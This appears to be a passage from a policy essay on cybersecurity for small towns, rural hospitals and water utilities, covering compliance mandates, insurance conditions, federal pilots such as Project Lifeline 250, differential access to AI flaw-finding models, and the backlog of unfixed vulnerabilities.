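Legislatures can also put the duty on the institution. Water utilities, many of which belong to towns, have one of the clearest compliance records. According to Tenable's *What water utilities need to know about cybersecurity compliance*, community systems serving more than 3,300 people must certify to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every five years that they have assessed their risks and prepared an emergency plan, both of which must cover cyber threats. The latest deadline for the smallest of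 these systems to certify their risk assessments was 30 June 2026, and their emergency plans are due six months later.

The EPA reported in May 2024 that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since the previous September had violated these requirements. Some had never changed the passwords that came with their equipment. Inspectors may have concentrated on utilities they already suspected, so the rate for all systems could be lower. Still, the law was more than five years old. It also requires fairly little, since a utility can honestly assess its weaknesses and then leave them unrepaired.

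Legal challenges can block stricter cybersecurity requirements. Kurrant's *Texas And White House Launch Free Cyber Defense Pilot* notes that the EPA tried to make states check water systems' cybersecurity during inspections, then withdrew the requirement after several states challenged it in court.

States are now placing security duties on local governments in general. A 2025 Ohio law requires each of them to adopt a security programme and forbids them to pay a ransom unless their governing body formally approves it. New York, where Warren County is located, passed a law the same year that requires municipalities to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and train employees annually. Prompt reporting could help warn neighbouring municipalities. The training requirement is less promising, because annual training seemed to achieve little at UC San Diego Health.

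These laws are too new to have a useful compliance record. The number of written programmes would be a poor measure of protection anyway, because a county with one IT employee can comply by having that person spend a month writing documents instead of installing patches.

A mandate can achieve more when it comes with funding. When New York gave its hospitals until October 2025 to meet new security rules, including multi-factor authentication and a named security chief, it also set aside up to $500 million for hospital technology. Few legislatures will spend that much, but one with less money could require fewer measures, or provide them as a shared service and let towns comply by joining.

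### Insurers as inspectors

Insurers can require multi-factor authentication or tested backups as a condition of coverage, without new legislation. A county board that ignores a federal bulletin may pay attention to a sharp increase in its premium. Some insurers also scan their customers' systems from the internet and alert them to weaknesses, which helps offices that have no one to run a scan.

The condition usually depends on what the customer writes on a form. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a policy held by International Control Services, an Illinois company that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A town clerk filling in a similar form might say the town uses multi-factor authentication because staff enter a code to read their email, without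 knowing that the contractor can log in remotely without one.

After a ransomware attack in February 2024, the city of Hamilton, Ontario, spent about C$18 million on response and recovery. Its insurer refused to pay because the city had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication. Hamilton has more than half a million residents, so a small town could find the insurer's condition even harder to meet.

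Refusing an insurance claim can motivate other cities to install security measures, but it doesn't install any itself, and the victim loses its insurance protection just when it needs money. Insurance conditions also have no effect on institutions that can't afford a policy.

### Project Lifeline 250

Even free help spreads slowly when each institution has to ask for it, as American rural hospitals have shown. In June 2024 the White House announced free and discounted services from large technology companies. By September about 350 of some 1,800 small and rural hospitals had taken them up, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Under a quarter of rural hospitals* (2024). Microsoft's own programme had more than 550 hospitals in early 2025, nearly a third of the country's rural hospitals, according to its *Enhancing cybersecurity for rural health resilience*. The National Rural Health Association's *700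 rural hospitals and counting* (2025) put the number at 700 by December, or about 39% if the total was still 1,800.

That level of participation is respectable for a voluntary scheme after 18 months, but it may mean no more than a security assessment. Some of the help was also temporary. Microsoft gave rural hospitals free security updates until 14 October 2026 for up to 250 computers running Windows 10, which it had stopped supporting. The extra year helped hospitals that used it to replace those computers, but the others faced the same expense a year later. Some larger rural hospitals could also get advanced security software free for a year, according to the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Sign up for the Cybersecurity Program for Rural Hospitals*.

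Twelve days after the Windows updates ended, the federal government launched Project Lifeline 250, a more intensive six-month pilot in South Carolina. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, runs it with the Department of Health and Human Services. Geller (2026) notes in *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals* that the pilot could produce lessons for health care nationwide.

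Companies provide the technology for free. *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina* (Starks, 2026) lists Abnormal AI, Cisco, Cyera, Microsoft, Rilian Partners, Trellix and Zscaler among them. They are to defend hospital networks, find and replace risky or outdated devices, and supply backup equipment so that hospitals can continue critical care after an attack. The state's police agency, its programme for protecting critical infrastructure and local governments are also involved. One participant is a hospital in the small city of Newberry (Greenville Business Magazine, *Newberry Hospital Chosen for Free Federal Cybersecurity Pilot Program*, 2026).

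This pilot is more useful than an assessment because it replaces devices. An assessment can show a hospital that its scanner is dangerously old, but it doesn't provide the money for a new one. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* similarly concluded from the institute's own pilot that "free" was not enough and that utilities needed hands-on technical help.

Officials have described success only in general terms, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has not said publicly what result would count as failure. *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the pilot is meant to evaluate technologies for use across the country. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Cairncross told an industry audience he wanted solutions at a workable cost that could grow to meet the threat.

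The evaluation should time how long each hospital takes to restore its patient records from backup, before the pilot and again a year after it ends. Comparable hospitals that did not take part should run the same test. Counting attacks would be less informative. If ten hospitals each had a 10% yearly risk, they would average half an attack between them in six months, so a winter without one would not show that the pilot had worked.

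The free help should end in late April 2027, and Starks reports that the cyber director's office has not said what happens then. New hardware will keep working for a while, but monitoring will stop unless someone pays for it. The hospital's staff may have built their routines around one company's product, which would put that company in a strong position to set the price. A hospital would be wise to ask what the service will cost after the six free months before accepting them.

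Project Watershed 250, a sister project in Texas, has the same difficulty. It began in August 2026 and brings free security and AI tools to water utilities, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead "Project Watershed 250" cybersecurity pilot* promises hands-on help with repairs as well as assessments. But eSecurity Planet's *Project Watershed 250* questions whether utilities can maintain the protections once donated support ends. Cairncross plans to "find a specific, concrete solution and then scale off of that", Cybersecurity Dive reports, but a solution that depends on donations will be hard to extend to 1,800 hospitals.

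### Advanced AI tools for defenders first

Some AI models are so good at finding software flaws that their makers hesitate to release them to everyone. A strategy called differential access, proposed in June 2025, would have developers control access to these abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do.

The proposal has three levels. Developers would promote low-risk abilities widely, including through early access or subsidies. They would give medium-risk abilities to vetted users and monitor their use. They would give the most dangerous abilities only to a few defenders. The level of access depends on the model's abilities, how much society relies on the defender, and how securely the defender can use the tool.

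The proposal recognises "low-maturity critical actors" as a separate category. A rural hospital is one example. Many people depend on it, so it deserves priority, but it has nobody to operate an advanced tool. Direct access could even increase the danger, because the hospital also has nobody to stop a criminal from stealing the login.

The more promising answer is to have someone else use the tool on the hospital's behalf. Developers could favour software makers and security companies whose work protects many customers. For the most dangerous models, the proposal suggests a service in which the government or another operator keeps control of the model, uses it to test the defences of organisations such as the hospital, and gives them the findings.

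Events in 2026 followed part of this plan. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April and gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in widely used software. Axios reports that senior security officials from more than a dozen states then asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to include them in projects testing new models' hacking abilities. OpenAI briefed some state and local officials. Anthropic said it had briefed most of the states, several of which already used its Claude Security product. It also made a test version of that product available to all its customers.

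Briefings and products do not give institutions a place in the testing programmes, and wider access would not by itself solve the problem. Axios warns that state and local governments probably lack the staff and money to fix everything that tools like Mythos would uncover. Some aren't rushing to obtain the tools for that reason. Chris Grove of the security company Nozomi Networks says that adding AI to poor security mainly produces a long list of problems.

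The states still had a good reason to ask, because a state that runs a monitoring centre could test a program used by 200 of its counties, report any flaws to the maker and tell the counties what to do until they are fixed. A county that tested the program alone would also have to wait for the maker to fix it.

### More flaws found than fixed

The repair bottleneck also affects organisations with far more expertise than a town. Anthropic's public dashboard lists 37,966 candidate software flaws found by its models. Outside security firms have reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. About 5,100 reports have gone to the maintainers of the affected software. More than 3,200 of those reports came directly from Anthropic and may include false alarms. The company says human review limits the pace.

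Fewer still are marked as fixed. In one review, VulnCheck found 202 flaws marked fixed and 2,096 reported but not confirmed as fixed. By November, the number marked fixed had risen by 15 to 217, while the number awaiting a confirmed fix had risen by 2,770 to 4,866, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

The situation is probably better than these figures suggest. Maintainers normally have 90 days before Anthropic publishes a flaw, so many of the newer reports were not yet overdue. Some flaws that the ledger does not mark as fixed may also have been fixed already. In June, VulnCheck criticised the ledger for going three weeks without an update. It also found fixes that seemed to predate Anthropic's reports, perhaps because the maintainers had discovered the flaws themselves.

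Software makers fixed nearly all of the flaws that Google's Project Zero reported, though it reported far fewer than Anthropic has. Many of Anthropic's reports go to open-source projects, which often rely on a few volunteers. Paying those volunteers might protect more small institutions than giving the institutions their own AI tools, because one repair can reach every user through an automatic update.

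A town that does run such a tool faces the bottleneck on a smaller scale. Suppose the tool finds 200 flaws in the town's systems and the IT employee can fix two a week, so fixing them all would take almost two years. VulnCheck found that attackers used only 1.4% of recorded flaws in general. If the same share applied here, attackers would use about three of the 200. A tool that could pick out those three would save the employee nearly all of that time. An unranked list would be little help, and the town might later have to explain to its insurer why it had left most of the flaws unfixed.
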